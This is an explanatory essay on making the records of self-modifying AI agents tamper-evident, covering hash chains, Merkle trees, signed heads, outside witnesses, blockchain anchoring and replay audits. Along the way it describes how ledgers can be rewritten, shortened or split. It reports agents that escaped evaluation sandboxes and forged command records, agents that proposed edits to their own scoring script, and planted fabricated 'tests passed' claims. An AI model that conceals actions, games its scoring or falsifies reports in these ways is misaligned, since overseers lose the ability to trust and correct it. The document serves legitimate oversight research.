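Haber and Stornetta also saw a use for time-stamping documents whose date is unimportant. A few of a company's papers may turn out much later to be incriminating. If the company routinely time-stamps all its papers, it is too late to alter the incriminating ones by the time anybody knows which they are. Entry 4, which records the blocked edit to the scoring script, could become incriminating after an accident. This protection is weaker if the operator sees at once that the entry is embarrassing, because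 it can then falsify the entry before sending any head to an outsider.

The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with Surety's then-current digest in the *New York Times*. Anyone with an old copy of the newspaper has a head that Surety cannot change.

Schneier and Kelsey designed a method for a computer that keeps its own log and may later be compromised. The method, also published in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), adds a secret key to the chain. For each entry, the computer uses the key to calculate an authentication code over the current chain digest, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the newest key and cannot work backwards to earlier ones, so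 they cannot forge codes for earlier entries. A trusted machine that knows the first key can recompute the others and check the log. Entries written after the takeover have no protection, because the attacker controls what the computer writes.

Crosby and Wallach allowed for the possibility that the keeper of the log may be dishonest from the start. Outside auditors collect signed heads and demand proof that the heads are consistent with one another. With a plain chain, that proof must include every entry between two heads, so Crosby and Wallach replaced the chain with a tree to make the proofs short.

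The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to authenticate websites. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, says that Certificate Transparency uses the tree-based method that Crosby and Wallach describe. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the same development from Haber and Stornetta to Certificate Transparency and builds on it by sealing the record of each AI agent session in an append-only tree.

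### Merkle trees and short proofs

In a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, each entry has its own digest at the bottom of the tree. The recorder hashes these digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest remains. This digest, the root, does the job of the head. For the six-entry ledger the tree looks like this:

```
            R
          /   \
         D     C
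       /   \   | \
      A     B  4  5
     / \   / \
    0   1 2   3
```

Hashing the digests of entries 0 and 1 together gives A. B is computed the same way from entries 2 and 3, and C from entries 4 and 5. Hashing A and B together gives D, and hashing D and C together gives the root R. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 in front of a pair of digests. Without such a marker, somebody could pass off a pair of digests as an entry, which is another case of the ambiguous boundaries problem.

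An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove this for entry 4, the operator sends the entry, the digest of entry 5, and D. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines the result with the digest of entry 5 to get C, combines D with C, and compares the result with the root. The auditor never sees the other five entries. In a chain, a proof for entry 2 would need the digest before it and everything after it, up to the head.

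A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor obtained the root D when the ledger had only entries 0 to 3. To prove that the six-entry ledger extends the old one, the operator sends C, and the auditor checks that D and C together give R. If the old ledger had ended at entry 2, the proof would need four digests: A, C and those of entries 2 and 3. The auditor could rebuild the old root from A and the digest of entry 2, and the new root from all four.

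For a large log, a tree proof is much smaller than a chain proof. Crosby and Wallach filled a tree with 80 million events by replaying a trace of four million events from their department's servers 20 times. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes. A hash chain would need 40 million digests on average, or 800 megabytes at 20 bytes each. Chain proofs grow linearly with the number of events, while tree proofs grow logarithmically. Doubling the log would double the size of a chain proof but add only one level to the tree, which needs 27 levels for 80 million events.

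| | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Work to add an entry | Constant | Grows with the logarithm of the log's length |
| Proof that an entry is in the log | Grows with the number of later entries | Logarithmic |
| Proof that a later log extends an earlier one | Grows with the number of entries in between | Logarithmic |
| Average inclusion proof at 80 million events | 800 MB | 3 KB |

Consistency proofs also stayed small, growing from about 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the distance between the two versions went from two events to two million. Extending a chain takes less computation, but this hardly matters in practice because digital signatures took 83% of the processing time when Crosby and Wallach's program added an event, and a signed chain would need them too.

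### When a ledger of self-modifications needs a tree

Most such ledgers will be far too small for this to matter. An agent that proposes ten patches a day, and logs one entry for each decision and one for each outcome, produces 7,300 entries in a year. Checking them all takes about a tenth of a second at the speed Nakrani measured. If an entry averages 5 kilobytes, the whole year fits in under 40 megabytes, which an auditor can download and read in full. Crosby and Wallach themselves accept plain chains where there are few events or where every auditor receives all of them. A chain is also easier to implement correctly, since the verifier is a short loop.

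Inclusion proofs help when one log serves many agents. A company that hosts 50,000 agents for its customers might keep all their patches in a single log and publish one root. An inclusion proof lets each customer check that its own agent's entries are in the log, without downloading other customers' entries or having access to them. The company could also keep a separate chain for each agent and put only the heads into a shared tree, so that each customer checks a small chain and one short proof.

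Logs of actions may need a different structure because they grow much faster than logs of self-modifications. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes an action log for agents on personal computers and uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain because its proofs are shorter. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes (14 digests of 32 bytes each). If an operator keeps actions and self-modifications in one log, the volume of actions will determine which structure it needs.

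An auditor can also use a tree to answer some questions about groups of entries. Crosby and Wallach let each entry carry a flag, and mark every point in the tree that has a flagged entry below it. The root also covers these marks. If the flag means "blocked", an auditor can ask for all blocked patches and receive entries 2 and 4, with proof that the log contains no others. The operator can leave out entries 0 and 1 because point A is unmarked, which shows that neither is flagged. The proof relies on the recorder having set the flags correctly, and an auditor can check that only by reading the entries themselves. For a ledger of a few thousand entries, it is simpler to send the auditor all of them.

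## Detecting a rewritten or shortened ledger

Anyone who can write the whole ledger file can get a false history past an auditor who reads the head from that file or asks the operator for it on the day of the audit.

Suppose the operator wants to hide entry 4, the blocked edit to the scoring script. It can delete the entry, renumber entry 5 as entry 4, set its previous digest to a86b21f3 and compute a new digest for it. Or it can simply cut the ledger off after entry 3. Here are the two false ledgers beside the true one:

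| | True ledger | Rewritten | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | Parsing tool, a86b21f3 | Parsing tool, a86b21f3 | Parsing tool, a86b21f3 |
| Entry 4 | Blocked scoring edit, 05e7d94c | Rule for the parsing tool, c7702e58 | |
| Entry 5 | Rule for the parsing tool, b93a4f18 | | |
| Entry count | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Head | b93a4f18 | c7702e58 | a86b21f3 |

Both false ledgers pass every check except the comparison with an independent head. An operator could forge a year's 7,300 entries in about a sixth of a second, assuming the 22 microseconds per event that Nakrani measured for recording.

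A blocked change is especially easy to remove this way. The blocked change in entry 4 left the agent as it was, so the state digest after entry 3 equals the one before entry 5, and removing entry 4 leaves no mismatch between them. If the operator removed entry 3 instead, the state digests on either side of the gap would not match.

An intruder can shorten the ledger without computing new digests, because every remaining entry is genuine. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test in which the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last event, which has no later event to check it against. A version that also grouped events into Merkle trees caught the tampering at all ten positions, because each tree kept the digests of its events. This works only while the intruder cannot alter the stored digests,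 and according to the paper, detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

An auditor who can inspect the running agent can also compare its state digest with the one at the end of the shortened ledger. They won't match because the agent still has the rule from entry 5. This check won't detect the shortening if the operator cuts off only blocked changes, or restores an old agent along with the old ledger.

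### Signed heads and erased keys

The recorder can sign each head together with the entry count. *RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026), an Internet-Draft about records of single AI runs, specifies a signature over the head of the event log. An intruder who can rewrite the file but not use the key cannot produce a valid signature for c7702e58. But the recorder signed a86b21f3 when it was the true head, so an intruder who has that old signature can still shorten the ledger by presenting it with only the first four entries.

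An auditor who relies on signed heads must trust whoever controls the key. A hardware module can prevent an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who takes over the recorder can still use the module to sign a false head, and the operator can do so at any time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests separating duties and using threshold signatures, where several parties each hold a share of the key and a minimum number must cooperate to sign. If signing requires a share held by an outsider, the operator can't sign a rewritten ledger alone. But the outsider has to keep earlier heads, or it may unknowingly help sign a false one.

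In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the recorder erases each key after use, so an intruder who seizes the recorder after entry 5 cannot alter entry 4 undetected. The intruder can still delete entries 4 and 5, but cannot then add a valid entry after entry 3, because that requires the erased key for entry 4. A ledger that stops at entry 3 might look like one from a machine that broke down, unless the auditor knows how many entries to expect.

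This method relies on the machine really erasing its keys. An operator who controlled the machine from the beginning could have kept the first key and computed all the others. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes Kelsey's own caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Yavuz, Ning and Reiter also object that logging schemes built on shared secret keys depend on a trusted server and do not let the public verify a log. Anyone who can check an authentication code can also compute one, so an auditor who received the keys could forge entries. Digital signatures avoid this because the public key can verify signatures but not create them. Yavuz and colleagues say signature-based schemes require a lot of computation, which matters for a busy server but hardly for an agent that proposes ten patches a day.

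### Timestamps and outside witnesses

The remaining remedies place something outside the operator's control. The IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, or RFC 3161, describes a time-stamping authority, a trusted third party that attests that data existed before a particular time. The recorder sends the head to the authority and gets back a signed token. If the operator rewrites Monday's entries on Friday, the operator can't get a token dated Monday for the new head.

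The token doesn't show that the head was the only one. An operator could have the authority stamp a true and a false version of the ledger on Monday and decide on Friday which to keep. The operator also holds the tokens, so it can discard those issued after entry 3 and present the shortened ledger with an honest older token. The auditor therefore has to trust the authority to date the tokens correctly and the operator to hand over every one. The authority's clock is a smaller worry. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets out a baseline policy with an accuracy of one second or better.

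A witness fills the gap by keeping each anchor the recorder sends it, which consists of the head and the entry count. In the example, the witness holds "6 entries, b93a4f18". The rewritten ledger has five entries and the shortened one has four, so both fail on the count alone. If the operator adds a harmless entry to bring the rewritten ledger back to six, the head still won't match.

halo-record, an open-source Python package that logs the actions of AI agents, works this way. It sends its witness only the record count and the digest of the latest record, not what the agent did. According to the project's documentation, a witness run by the operator gives the operator's customers no assurance. In one of its examples, the witness is a file on the same computer as the log, which shows how the commands work but doesn't protect against someone with access to both files.

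A witness can show that entries present at the time of an anchor have not been removed or changed since. The documentation's claim that a witness establishes completeness holds only for entries that the recorder wrote.

According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the package's author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by hosting a witness for others. He says adoption is early and that most users are engineers and security researchers trying it out. The hosted witness was available only in early access, so a customer who wants assurance from halo-record may need to find another witness or run one.

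A witness could also lose its records or help the operator replace them. Using several witnesses reduces these risks, because one honest witness with intact records is enough to contradict a false ledger, provided the auditor knows to ask it.

Public transparency logs reduce the need to trust a single witness's private records. The recorder submits its head to a log that anyone can read and receives a proof that the log includes it. Outsiders can then check that the log only grows. The developers of hark, an early-stage program for running and recording agents on Linux, report anchoring a run in the public log of Sigstore, a software-signing service, and checking its inclusion from a second machine. The log's keeper could still show different versions to different people, so outsiders need to compare its heads as they would an operator's.

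### Two auditors, two ledgers

An operator can deceive auditors without rewriting anything they have already seen, by keeping two ledgers from the start. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Suppose the operator gives its safety team the true ledger and a regulator a version without entry 4, then extends both whenever the agent proposes another patch. Each auditor sees a valid ledger that continues correctly from the last head it stored.

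The two auditors can compare heads to check whether the operator has shown them the same history. The safety team has "6 entries, b93a4f18" and the regulator has "5 entries, c7702e58". The counts may differ only because one auditor looked later, so they compare the ledgers at the shorter length. After five entries, the safety team's ledger had the digest 05e7d94c, but the regulator's has c7702e58, so the operator has given them different histories. With a Merkle tree, they could instead ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it would be unable to produce.

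Signatures help prove the deception, though they cannot prevent it. If the operator signed two different heads for the same entry count, the auditors can show both signatures to a court. Without signatures, the operator could accuse one of the auditors of inventing a head.

Auditors who don't know about each other can't compare what they were shown, which is one reason to send anchors to a place they will all consult. In the tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, only the version with an external anchor detected a split view, and it did so at all ten positions tried. The tests checked the false branch against the true branch's anchors, so they show that the comparison works once somebody makes it.

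### The exposure window

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the recorder sent it. Suppose the recorder sends an anchor every hour and the agent proposes a patch every five minutes, with one entry per patch. Just before an anchor is due, 12 entries are not yet covered. Anyone who controls the recorder at that moment can delete, reorder or rewrite them, and the next anchor will commit to the false version. On average, about six entries are exposed. If the recorder writes separate entries for decisions and outcomes, both figures double.

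The recorder dated entry 4 at 10:32:07. With anchors on the hour, the operator has just under 28 minutes to remove it, which is plenty of time for an operator who gets an automatic alert when a change is blocked. After 11:00, a ledger without entry 4 will not match the witness's record.

The recorder could shorten the window by sending anchors more often, or immediately after certain events. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends individual anchors for high-impact events, such as privilege changes and policy exceptions, and periodic batches for routine ones. For an agent that proposes only a few patches a day, the recorder could send an anchor after every entry, which would leave an outside intruder very little to rewrite. A dishonest operator could still alter an entry before anchoring it.

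A stricter design would have the installer wait for a receipt from the witness before applying an approved patch. The witness would then already hold a head covering any patch that took effect by the normal route. However, the agent couldn't change while the witness was offline, and the rule wouldn't protect the records of blocked changes, because those changes never reach the installer.

The operator may also delay an anchor on purpose, a weakness that *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges, or lose its connection for a few hours. Both lengthen the window between anchors. If anchors are due on a fixed schedule, such as every hour, even when nothing has changed, the witness can notice a missing one and ask why.

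### What anchoring costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* provides measurements for one full design, which logs agents' actions. The recorder chains the events, then builds a Merkle tree over each batch, called an epoch. It hashes the tree's root M<sub>t</sub> together with the result for the previous epoch:

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> || R<sub>t−1</sub>)

A short program on a public blockchain stores R<sub>t</sub> with a pointer to the previous epoch, the sender's address and the time, but never the events themselves. If somebody later removes a whole epoch, the next one points to a value that no remaining epoch produces.

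Logging an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds in the full system, versus 20.3 for plain JSON logging. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepares and signs an anchor at the end of each epoch. Most of this testing used synthetic events on a single computer, but a replay of 38 events from real coding-agent runs showed a similar pattern.

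To estimate the price, they sent 100 anchors to a test network and measured the computation that the blockchain charges for. The next table shows their projections for 100,000 events at one event per second, on Ethereum itself and on a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Events per anchor | Exposure window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
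| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These figures assume an ether price of $2,500 and particular network fees, both of which fluctuate. At those prices, anchoring a ledger every hour would cost about $20 a year on layer 2 and about $60,000 directly on Ethereum. Cost is therefore a weak argument against blockchain anchoring in general, though it is a good reason not to use Ethereum directly.

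### Blockchain or a simpler witness

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues for a blockchain mainly because organisations can end up in a dispute without having agreed on a neutral third party. Suppose one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, and the result causes damage. Each company may distrust the other's witness. A public blockchain lets either company, or a court, check the commitment later, even if the operator has gone bankrupt.

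A verifier still has to know which blockchain program and which sender's address belong to the recorder, and the paper leaves the operator to publish these separately. An operator that gave two auditors different addresses could again present a split view, with a valid anchor for each version. The auditor also needs the ledger's contents, which the blockchain doesn't hold. If the only copy is gone, the anchor proves only that a log existed. Many layer-2 networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, so an outage can widen the exposure window, though it doesn't undo earlier anchors.

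*Agent Flight Recorder* favours blockchain anchoring but says that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on an auditor. It didn't compare these alternatives with its own system, so its measurements show that blockchain anchoring is affordable but not that it works better. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also favours a blockchain but accepts that timestamps, transparency logs or private ledgers could work, as long as the trust each one requires is explicit.

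The simpler witness seems better for most ledgers of self-modifications. The likely auditors, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator, are usually known in advance, and each can keep its own anchors. An anchor needs 40 bytes, 32 for the head and 8 for the count, so a year of hourly anchors takes about 350 kilobytes. A blockchain is more useful as an extra witness when nobody knows who will later need to check the ledger.

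### Audits when agents can hide the evidence

Economists have also asked whether the prospect of an audit would deter an agent from misbehaving. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to spend on concealment, for instance by rewriting its command history. The agent's provider commits to a random choice of evaluators and sets the penalty and the agent's training objective. The agent knows the odds and responds to them correctly.

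In the standard economics of crime, a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. Concealment changes the calculation. For each way of hiding a violation, let g be the gain, c the cost of concealment, d the chance that an audit finds the surviving evidence, and S the penalty. The violation doesn't pay if the probability of an audit is at least

p = (g − c) / (d × S)

and the provider has to satisfy this for the agent's most profitable way of hiding. With invented numbers, take a gain of 10, a concealment cost of 4 and evidence that survives half the time. A penalty of 1,200 then makes it enough to audit 1% of cases, since 6 / (0.5 × 1,200) = 0.01. If the same effort erased the evidence completely, d would be zero, and no penalty or audit rate would deter the agent.

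Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to set penalties larger than the loss of the task's reward. If the agent can spend resources to learn about the audit in advance, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate, however large the penalty.

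Outside anchors help with the first condition. Once a witness has the ledger's head, an agent that alters entry 4 leaves a mismatch, which the provider can penalise even if nobody can recover the original text. Before the next anchor, erasing an entry may still be easy, so the time between anchors affects deterrence as well as detection. Checking the ledger at unpredictable times may help with the second condition, but only if the agent cannot read the schedule.

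The model also predicts that stricter audits lead agents that still break the rules to hide their actions better, so auditors may catch a smaller share of violations. A drop in detected violations could then mean either fewer violations or better concealment.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some developed ways to make command records show actions they had not taken. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence of the main violation survived these attempts, but the other two conditions failed. The agents expected to lose at most their credit for the task, and the grader was fixed in advance, so they had reason to investigate it.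 Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that stopped would earn nothing, so an unauthorised attempt could not leave it worse off.

An agent is in a similar position when the gate blocks its forbidden patches but imposes no penalty. Under the model, the agent then has no reason not to try editing the scoring script. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping, which here could mean rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't pass a test honestly.

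Gans and Holden's paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. The penalty may be its weakest part, because they caution that writing a penalty into the objective does not necessarily change how an actual agent ranks its options. The proposed remedy also works only on the agent. An operator tempted to rewrite the ledger has no training objective that someone else can adjust, and a fine can't exceed what the operator can pay.

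## What a valid chain leaves out

Hash chains and anchors protect an entry once the recorder has written it, but they don't prevent or reveal earlier mistakes or lies. A ledger can pass every check against an anchor that an honest witness has held for months and still omit a proposal or describe one wrongly.

Integrity means nobody has altered the log's entries since the recorder wrote them. Completeness means the recorder wrote an entry for everything it should have. Truth means each entry was accurate when written. Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold, as three variations on the six-entry example show.

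| Property that fails | What happens | Does the chain expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The recorder writes all six entries correctly. A week later, the operator changes "tenfold" to "twofold" in entry 2. | Yes, if the auditor has an earlier anchor |
| Completeness | The gate blocks the edit to the scoring script, but the recorder writes nothing. The rule that relies on the parsing tool becomes entry 4. | No |
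| Truth | The recorder writes all six entries, but entry 5 lists its tests as passed although nobody ran them. | No |

In the completeness case, the ledger has five entries, numbered 0 to 4, and each digest follows correctly from the one before. The numbering has no gap because the recorder assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Zhao points out that ISA 315, an international auditing standard, separates occurrence (the recorded events took place) from completeness (every event was recorded). An invented approval would fail the occurrence test, which here is part of truth.

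### Why signatures cannot show that nothing is missing

Suppose an operator claims that its agent never proposed a change to its own scoring in September. An audit under Zhao's proposed scheme for claims about an agent's actions can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a violation. It is supported if the records cover every relevant event and none is a violation. Otherwise it is undecidable.

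In Zhao's simple model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It can omit events but never invents them. Independent writers, such as another team's mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

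The ledger would be identical, down to the digests and signatures, whether the agent never proposed a change to its scoring in September or proposed one that the gate blocked and the recorder didn't log. A rule that reads only the ledger must therefore give the claim "the agent proposed no change" the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent had proposed a change, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it hadn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

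Adding a witness doesn't help if it receives only the heads that the recorder computes, because those are also the same in both histories.

The proof depends on the premise that a violation could have happened without changing any independent record. If a customer runs a relay between the agent and the gate, and the relay logs every proposal, then a history with the violation and one without it leave different records, and the premise fails. An auditor therefore needs to know who else saw the proposals. Zhao treats the independent record as necessary but not sufficient, since the agent might have a route that avoids the relay.

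Contradicting the operator's claim takes much less evidence. If the ledger contains entry 4, the agent did propose an edit to its scoring, even if many other entries are missing. This assumes that the operator never invents entries. That is reasonable for an embarrassing entry like this one, but an operator might well invent a successful test run.

An independent record can reveal a gap without explaining it. In Zhao's constructed teaching example, an agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped its entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classes the fourth email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The method still needs to be tested on real records.

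### Twenty-eight false records with valid chains

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran the experiment that Zhao cites in support of this argument. They added a hash chain to the record that aider, a harness for programming tasks, keeps of each run. They then falsified the record as it was being written, using a small piece of code that intercepted the function that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, the code left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed after the change.

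The chain verified on all 28 runs. This was certain in advance, because the chain covered whatever the harness wrote.

Meanwhile, a process outside the harness logged every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. A checking program then compared this log with the harness's own record. It counted text that appeared only in the outside log as an omission, and text that appeared only in the harness's record as a fabrication or a rewrite. It found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, and reported nothing on 28 ordinary aider records. The researchers later repeated the runs with false records under stricter isolation between the harness and the outside log, and got the same counts.

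A perfect score is less impressive when the researchers know what they have planted. The harness also handled only a single turn, no task ran for more than seven minutes, and the design assumes an honest operator. Dai and colleagues therefore ran harder tests, in which they altered one place in each record:

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 after the researchers added more |
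| Three harnesses, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The second test is better evidence because nobody could adjust its rules to fit the results. The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending to the model, such as the output of the last tool call.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the rule checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the outside log. A repaired rule, which normally let each logged sentence account for only one sentence in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. In a ledger of self-modifications, one genuine approval could similarly be used for two installations, so each approval needs an identifier that the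 installer accepts only once.

The comparison also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another programming harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model for a single one, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified program, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, mostly for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected one of the call's arguments. If one of those calls had proposed a change to the agent, the proposal would have been lost before it reached a gate.

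Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. When Dai and colleagues asked a model whether aider's records were faithful, it called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It recognised all 14 fabrications, which described a test run whose output was not in the record, but an omission gives a reader no such clue.

An outside log can also contain false information. In 14 runs, the researchers set up a third harness to replace the output of a failing test with a passing summary before the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic held the same false summary. But the outside log also held exit codes, the numbers programs use to report success or failure to the operating system, and these showed that the summary was false in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A gate should take test results directly from the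 process that ran the tests, because a summary from the agent's harness may be false.

### Writing the entry at the point of change

A second log can reveal a missing entry afterwards. Designers can also make it hard for a patch to take effect without an entry. This requires that the only path by which a patch can take effect also writes the entry, and that the agent cannot write to the ledger.

On an ordinary server, file permissions can enforce most of this. The agent's account can read its instructions, tools and harness code but not change them. Only the installer's account can change them, and the installer acts only after the recorder has stored the gate's decision. The recorder uses a separate account whose credentials the agent never receives. Agents have altered traces stored on the systems where they run, so the ledger should be on a system they cannot reach.

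*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives a formal version of this design. Its agents can only propose changes to a shared state, such as the billing records of a clinic. A "meta-agent", which despite its name works through a fixed checklist, is the only component that can change the state or write to the log. For each proposal, it does the following:

1. It computes the state that the proposal would produce.
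2. It checks this candidate against each invariant in turn and stops at the first failure.
3. If an invariant fails, it leaves the current state alone and adds one entry for the refusal. Some failures also send the proposal to a person.
4. If every invariant holds, it adopts the new state and adds one entry for the approval.

The paper proves that the log grows by exactly one entry per decision and that no other step can add to it. In this model, adopting a new state and adding its entry are a single step, so an approved change cannot exist without its entry. Each blocked proposal also gets an entry, whereas many systems log only the changes they install.

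The guarantee covers a proposal only once it reaches the meta-agent. The proof doesn't cover the harness, so a harness that dropped tool calls, as SWE-agent does, could lose a proposal before then. In an extended version, a human counsellor can also make decisions and write entries, and may approve changes that break an invariant. The proofs deserve some caution because the author reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing them.

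It is also hard to be sure that only one path exists. In Dai and colleagues' first setup, the harness inherited the login details for the database holding the outside log. It could have added rows in the outside writer's name, though none of the five harnesses did. For later runs, the researchers gave each writer a separate database account that could add rows only under its own name, and confirmed that the database refused a row from the wrong account. The database's owner could still delete rows, so this doesn't protect against the operator.

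They also closed every network route except the one through the logging process. At first, this stopped the harness from downloading a file that listed each model's limits, so it fell back on a much shorter reply limit, and seven runs ended after a single call. An operator who closes a working agent's other network routes should expect similar problems.

Changes to a self-modifying agent may bypass the recorder by many routes. The agent may be able to edit its instruction file from the command line, a package manager may update a library that one of its tools uses, or another program may write to the agent's skills folder. Each route has to be closed or made to go through the recorder.

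### Replaying the approved patches

An auditor can test whether a change has bypassed the ledger by rebuilding the agent from it. The example ledger has these state digests, invented as before except that c41f07a2 is the one from entry 4:

| Entry | Patch | Decision | State digest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting state | none | 6d20e8b1 |
| 1 | Rule to rerun the tests | approved | 92fb3c57 |
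| 2 | Tenfold tool budget | blocked | 92fb3c57 |
| 3 | Parsing tool | approved | c41f07a2 |
| 4 | Edit to the scoring script | blocked | c41f07a2 |
| 5 | Rule that relies on the parsing tool | approved | e8135d6b |

The auditor starts with a saved copy of the files from entry 0 and applies patches 1, 3 and 5 in order. After each patch, the auditor computes the state digest and compares it with the digest in that patch's entry. The last digest should be e8135d6b. A program outside the agent's control then hashes the live agent's files, and the result should also be e8135d6b.

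If the live agent's digest is 17a9c40e instead, at least one lasting change has no accurate entry. The two manifests show which file differs, for instance instructions.md, and an ordinary file comparison finds the extra line, such as permission to skip slow tests. The replay also exposes one kind of false entry. If the ledger records a different patch from the one the installer applied, the digests will not match.

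Replay works only if a patch has the same result every time, as replacing a line in a text file does. A patch that has the installer fetch the newest version of a library may give a different result in September than it did in March, so the ledger should refer to the exact files that the installer received.

The check misses some changes. If somebody alters a file after one comparison and restores it before the next, the digests match both times. Comparing digests at the start of every session, and saving the digest in that session's log, shortens the time in which this can happen. The check also misses changes to anything the manifest leaves out, such as the weights of a rented model.

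Replay cannot reveal that a blocked patch is missing from the log, because a blocked patch doesn't change the agent's state. If the recorder had never written entries 2 and 4, the replay would still end at e8135d6b and match the live agent. Replay can therefore detect when an operator omits an approved patch that is still in force, but not when an operator omits a blocked one, which may be the entry an investigator most wants to see.

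### Finding a missing blocked change

Evidence of a blocked patch has to be created when the agent proposes the patch. One method is for the gate to number each proposal on arrival, before it reads the contents. In the example, the edit to the scoring script would be proposal 4. If the ledger later contains proposals 1, 2, 3 and 5, the auditor knows that proposal 4 is missing. The entry's own sequence number cannot reveal this gap because the recorder assigns it later, and only to entries it writes.

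If the recorder drops the latest proposals, the remaining numbers show no gap. The gate can deal with this by reporting its running total to a witness at fixed times, even when the total has not changed.

A dishonest operator who controls both the gate and the recorder can reuse number 4. Receipts make that riskier. When a proposal arrives, the gate returns a signed receipt with the number, the time and the digest of the patch, here 7be1904c. Anyone who holds the receipt can later demand the matching entry. The agent is a poor choice of holder because it may have an incentive to lose the receipt for an edit to its scoring. A relay run by the customer would be a better holder. It could forward each proposal, keep the receipt and report any proposal for which the gate returned none.

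All of this assumes that the proposal leaves the agent's harness. If the harness drops it first, the model's output may be the only remaining evidence. The method of Dai and colleagues might help, though they did not test it on self-modifications. A logging process between the harness and the model would capture every reply, including any request to submit a patch. An auditor could then look for each of those requests in the ledger.

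The model's provider may also have copies of the model calls, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their own log byte for byte. For two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. These copies also matched, but an auditor relying on the provider alone would have missed roughly a quarter of the calls.

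An agent may also skip the gate and try to edit a file directly. If the file permissions work, the operating system refuses the attempt. Because the attempt never reaches the gate, it leaves no gap in the gate's numbering. The operating system can log such refusals, and the recorder can copy them into the ledger, labeled as attempts that bypassed the gate to distinguish them from blocked proposals.

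### Patches that change the recorder or the gate

Suppose the agent proposes a new version of the recorder that saves space by writing only approved patches. The gate approves it, the old recorder logs the change as entry 6, and the new recorder takes over from entry 7. The chain still verifies, the entry numbers have no gap, and a replay matches the live agent. But the ledger no longer records blocked patches, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent had stopped proposing bad ones.

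The safest design prevents the agent's patches from changing the recorder or the gate. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, for example, the agents cannot change the meta-agent's procedure. People will still need to update these programs, and sometimes an agent will write the update. Before a new recorder starts, the old one should write an entry with the new program's digest, and a witness should receive an anchor that covers that entry. An auditor can then tell which program wrote each part of the ledger and inspect the code of both.

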